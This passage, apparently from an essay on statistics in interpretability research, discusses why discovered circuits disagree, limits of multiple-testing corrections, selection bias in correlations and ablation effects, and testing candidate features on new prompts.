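Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the layers they point to, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. But about 40% of these pairs were circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which always agreed with others of the same size. For circuits of up to 2,000 edges, the results imply that the full statements disagree in about 45% of equal-size pairs. Across all sizes, random circuits disagreed with others of equal size more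 often than discovered ones did (42.3% against 27.5%), so the searches find some real structure.

A multiple-testing correction can't resolve this disagreement, because different ways of removing a component measure different effects. If one researcher tries 50 combinations of analysis choices and reports the best, repeating all 50 in every shuffle gives a valid p-value. But if 50 researchers each use one combination, their analyses can all be valid and still reach conflicting conclusions. Mahale found that standardising even the most influential choice, the scoring method, reduced the disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

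The circuits may have different edges but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying text from five models, using words of different frequencies. The edges differed between circuits, but those found with words of one frequency also helped with words of another. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

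Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* aren't interchangeable, since knowing which prompts one circuit gets right is almost no help in predicting which ones another gets right. Both findings can hold, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method, whereas Mahale changed the method and used a different task. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so we still don't know how often published circuits would change in this way.

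### Exploration without error guarantees

A researcher might reasonably object that most of this doesn't matter for exploratory work. If the aim is to find 20 latents worth investigating, a few useless ones require only some extra experiments, while a strict correction could discard the most interesting candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself exempts work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and Guo and colleagues agree that association scores remain useful for finding candidates.

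Statistical significance can also be a poor guide to importance. With 100,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.02 passes a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 latents, although such a latent is almost no help in predicting refusal. Someone who wants to know how a network works has good reason to prefer causal experiments. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that showing a correlation is causal requires an intervention, and that measuring the same activations again is not enough.

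These arguments seem right about how to search, but they don't change what the published numbers mean. Readers take p < 0.001 to mean that chance would rarely produce such a result, and a correlation of 0.34 to mean that new prompts would give roughly the same value. If the researcher computed these numbers on the prompts that suggested the latent, without correcting for the search, they will mislead readers. An exploratory study can avoid this by ranking its candidates without reporting p-values.

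Causal experiments have the same problem, because the size of an ablation effect is also estimated from a sample, and selection can inflate it just as it inflates a correlation. Interventions also need controls. In the re-examination of the H-Neurons finding, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much as suppressing the H-Neurons did. An early steering test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* pushed a latent in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero, although the latent did have an effect.

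Testing candidate features on new prompts usually takes little compute for language models. Ablating 20 candidates on 200 new prompts takes 4,200 runs, including 200 without ablation. A researcher who plans to do this can search the original prompts however they like, and the ablation effects will be free of selection bias as long as they report all 20.
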